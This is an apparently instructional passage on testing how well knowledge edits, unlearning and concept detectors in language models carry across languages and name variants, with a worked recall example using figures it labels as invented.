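Edits reach other languages less reliably. In *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, Beniwal and colleagues (2024) edited facts in one language and tested them in others. They used three languages written in the Latin alphabet (English, French and Spanish) and three written in Indian scripts (Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali). The edits often failed to carry over, mainly between a Latin-alphabet language and one with an Indian script.

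A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one because the model may not connect the Hindi name with the English one, or it may retrieve the new answer but fail to write it in Hindi. To tell these apart, a researcher could put the Hindi name into an otherwise English question. If the model then gives the new answer, the edit reached the Hindi name, and the failure probably came from the rest of the Hindi question or from writing the answer in Hindi.

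Unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget something, has similar limits. In *Every Language Counts* (2024), Lu and Koehn trained models on false information and found that it spread from the language in which a model learned it to others. Unlearning it only in English didn't remove it from other languages and could reinforce it. Removing it from every language required unlearning it in both English and the language of the original text.

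Favouritism that a model learns from Chinese texts could also affect its English answers. Training the model to stop showing it in English might then improve the English answers but leave the Chinese ones unchanged. A developer who claims to have removed favouritism should therefore repeat the audit with other names and in other languages.

### Testing a detector on names it hasn't seen

The usual way to test a detector is to divide the sentences at random into training and test sets. That puts "the United States" in both, so the detector can score well by recognizing the words. To find out what the detector misses, an auditor has to keep some names out of the training set entirely.

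A test on "America" is too easy if "United States of America" stays in the training set, because the two names share a token. The auditor should either leave both names out of training or report the result separately. Training on Japanese while leaving out Chinese would also weaken the test, because the Chinese name 美国 and the Japanese name 米国 share a character. A stricter test would leave out both languages.

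The auditor should also exclude metonymic uses of "Washington" and "the White House" from training. The test should include "Washington" as a government, a city, a state and a person, and count only the government as a mention of the United States. The auditor should report results separately for sentences where the clue to its meaning comes before the name and sentences where it comes after.

The negative examples should include Canada, Britain and other countries that appear in similar texts, and should cover every language and every kind of name in the test. If all the Chinese examples are about the United States, the detector can succeed by recognizing the Chinese language. Another check is to swap country names in the same sentences. If the detector stays active when "Canada" replaces "the United States", it is responding to the rest of the sentence.

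The auditor then chooses a threshold t that gives a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%:

P(score > t | not the United States) = 0.01.

At this threshold, the recall for each kind of name is the share of its mentions that the detector finds. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of all mentions and has recall rᵢ, the overall recall is

R = Σ wᵢ rᵢ.

The following example uses invented figures:

| Kind of name | Share of mentions | Recall | Contribution to overall recall |
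|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical names | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Aliases | 20% | 80% | 16.0% |
| Metonyms | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Translations | 20% | 60% | 12.0% |
| All mentions | 100% | | 80.5% |

An auditor who tested only canonical names would report a recall of 95%, but the detector finds only 80.5% of all mentions. About four in ten of the mentions it misses are translations. Even the 80.5% could mislead if the model favours the United States only when it writes about the country in Chinese. The relevant figure would then be the recall on Chinese names, which could be below the 60% average for translations.

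Overall recall also depends on how often each kind of name appears in the texts. If the auditor uses the same detector on conversations in which 80% of mentions are translations and 20% are canonical names, its recall falls to 67%. Reporting recall separately for each kind of name lets other auditors calculate the overall figure for their own texts.

A single false-positive rate can hide a similar problem. Suppose the test contains 98,000 mentions of other things, including 10,000 of Canada and Britain. The detector wrongly activates on 8% of the Canada and Britain mentions and 0.2% of the rest. That makes 976 false positives, or about 1% overall. An auditor who looked only at that 1% wouldn't notice that the detector often mistakes Canada and Britain for the United States.

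The auditor should also test a separate threshold for each language. If that doesn't raise recall on Chinese names much above 60%, the auditor needs Chinese training examples or a different detector.

Even a large test can contain too few names. A thousand sentences with "USA" measure the recall for "USA" precisely, but they don't show how the detector will do on "the States". One country has only a handful of common aliases, so the auditor should train a new detector with each alias left out in turn, then do the same for several other countries. The spread of the results would give a rough idea of how badly a detector might do on a name that nobody thought to test.
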